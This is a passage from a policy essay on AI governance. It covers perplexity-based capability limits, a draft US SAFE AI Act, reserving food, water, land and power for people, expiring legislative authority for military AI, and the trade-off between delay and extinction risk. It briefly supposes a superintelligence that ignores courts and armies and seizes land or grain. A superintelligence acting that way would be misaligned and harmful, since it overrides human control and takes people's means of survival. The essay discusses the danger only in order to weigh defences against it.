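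A perplexity limit might still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best models overall. If this result holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve perplexity would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. If progress did slow by half, a two-year warning would still become a four-year one.

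### What the SAFE AI Act would add

A law could supply the inspector and the penalties that the OpenAI proposal lacks. Three members of the US House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would let a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make companies specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and on the resources that go into building them. The office could in effect ban AI research that runs without people, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

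The bill is still a discussion draft. If it passed, the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

AI models could improve a lot in that time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, it would fall by 0.23 in 18 months, which would have taken more than ten years at the earlier rate. This is one company's result, and less than a year of data may not predict the next 18 months. Still, a rule that limits growth can be out of date before it takes effect, so the emergency power may matter more at first than the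 detailed limits.

The Act would also bind only companies under US law. These companies make most of the strongest models, so the Act could slow the most advanced work, but other companies would catch up unless their governments adopted similar limits.

### Protecting food, land and energy in advance

If prevention fails or comes too late, people will have to rely on whatever means of adapting they have protected. Public payments and shares in AI companies can help. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every US citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. But if food prices rise faster than the payments, the money will buy less food, a problem that a claim to the food itself avoids.

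India created such a claim with a 2013 law that entitles about two-thirds of its people to cheap grain, usually 5 kilograms a month each, which the government now gives away free. A similar guarantee in Bengal in 1943 would have provided the same amount of food even as the price of rice rose more than fivefold. Five kilograms a month supplies roughly 580 calories a day, about a quarter of what a person needs, so a full guarantee would have to be several times larger.

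Governments can also set resources aside before anyone bids for them. South Africa's 1998 water law reserves 25 litres per person a day for basic human needs, plus enough water to sustain river ecosystems, before other users get their shares. Many South Africans still lack a reliable supply because the law doesn't ensure that pipes get built, but a mine cannot lawfully buy the reserved water. A similar law could require power companies to supply homes, farms and water pumps before data centres. Another could reserve farmland for food. Crops cover only about 12% of the world's land, so industry would have plenty of other places to build. Farmland also needs a tolerable climate, so such a law would have to be combined with a cap on waste heat.

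A claim to land lasts longer if its owners cannot sell it in a bad year. The 1887 law that split tribal land into individual plots allowed many of the plots to pass to outsiders. In Samoa, by contrast, about four-fifths of the land belongs to extended families under customary law, and the constitution forbids its sale. But families can't easily borrow against such land to start a business.

Food stocks can delay a famine. The world's grain stocks equal about 30% of a year's use, and roughly half of the stocks are in China. If harvests fell by a quarter and countries shared everything they had, the stocks would fill the gap for about 14 months. They would help people through a war or a collapse in trade if farms then recovered. If AI-run industry had permanently taken the farmland, the stocks would only postpone the famine.

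### Keeping governments dependent on people

All these protections need a government that continues to honour them. One way to encourage this is to make officials return to voters or their representatives for things they need. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so an army that defied Congress would soon lose its lawful funding. Laws could likewise make permission to run police and military AI systems expire unless an elected legislature renewed it. If engineers built in the expiry, a ruler who cancelled elections would lose the use of these systems. Other laws could require human officers to make arrests or approve the use of weapons, so that they could still refuse.

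Such rules slow decisions. A country whose weapons need an officer's approval may lose to one whose weapons don't, so governments would need agreements about these rules too. The rules also create weak points, because whoever controls the renewal can threaten to withhold it.

Many measures that protect people's means to adapt are useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Food stores help in a war, and giving water pumps priority for power helps in a blackout. People can therefore support such measures without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

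These measures work best against AI-run businesses that lawfully outbid people for necessities. They would do little against a superintelligence that could ignore courts and armies, because it could also seize reserves of land or grain. People who expect that danger therefore give priority to preventing it.

### Which mistake is worse?

People have to choose their precautions before they know which harms they could have adapted to, so they can err in either direction.

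| What people do | If they could have adapted | If they could not have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI in advance | They lose some of its benefits until they lift the restrictions | They avoid the harm, provided that the restrictions work |
| Rely on adapting later | They enjoy the benefits and repair the damage | They lose the means to repair the damage |

If people rely on adapting to a fatal harm, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, because the harm leaves no survivors, resources, time or livable alternative. A government that bans a harmless technology also makes a mistake, but it can correct that one by lifting the ban.

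An unnecessary ban on building superintelligence would be hard to recognize, because nobody would see whether the technology was safe without building it. The ban may then last for decades after the reasons for it have gone, especially if companies or officials benefit from it. A well-designed ban would therefore state from the start what evidence would end it.

Whether a precaution against extinction is justified depends partly on how likely the danger is and how much the precaution would reduce it. Some people conclude that any such precaution is justified, but almost any decision could conceivably lead to extinction. AI might kill everyone, or a ban on AI might leave people defenceless against a pandemic that AI would have stopped. If a tiny chance of extinction outweighed everything else, people would have to both ban AI and allow it.

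A rough calculation shows how price and probability trade off. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A delay then costs 6 million lives a year, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Delay saves more lives than it costs if

*r* × 8.2 billion > *y* × 6 million

where *r* is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of extinction and *y* is its length in years.

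| Length of delay | Lives lost by waiting | Reduction in extinction risk needed to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 10 years | 60 million | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50 years | 300 million | 3.7 percentage points |

If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, each of these reductions would have to be about ten times as large, and a 50-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 37 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. On most of these assumptions, anyone who takes the risk seriously can easily justify a short delay but not a very long one.

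But the delay has to reduce the risk. If researchers learn nothing during a five-year pause, and companies then build the same system with the same 10% chance of killing everyone, people gain five more years of life but are no safer afterward. A pause that only careful countries observe could raise the risk by letting careless ones take the lead.

Demanding proof of safety would not settle the matter either, but it makes sense to ask for much stronger evidence about superintelligence than about a bridge. *Resources for Chapter 12* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the objection that nobody will ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so people must accept some risk. People do use new medicines and bridges that nobody can prove are perfectly safe, but if one of those fails, most of humanity is unharmed.

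Finally, precautions can also do harm that cannot be undone. A world government with enough surveillance to stop every secret AI project could also stop every opposition party, and bombing data centres to enforce a ban could start a nuclear war. Limits that expire unless legislatures renew them, and inspectors who monitor chips instead of people, would reduce these dangers while still allowing governments to tighten the rules if evidence of danger grew.
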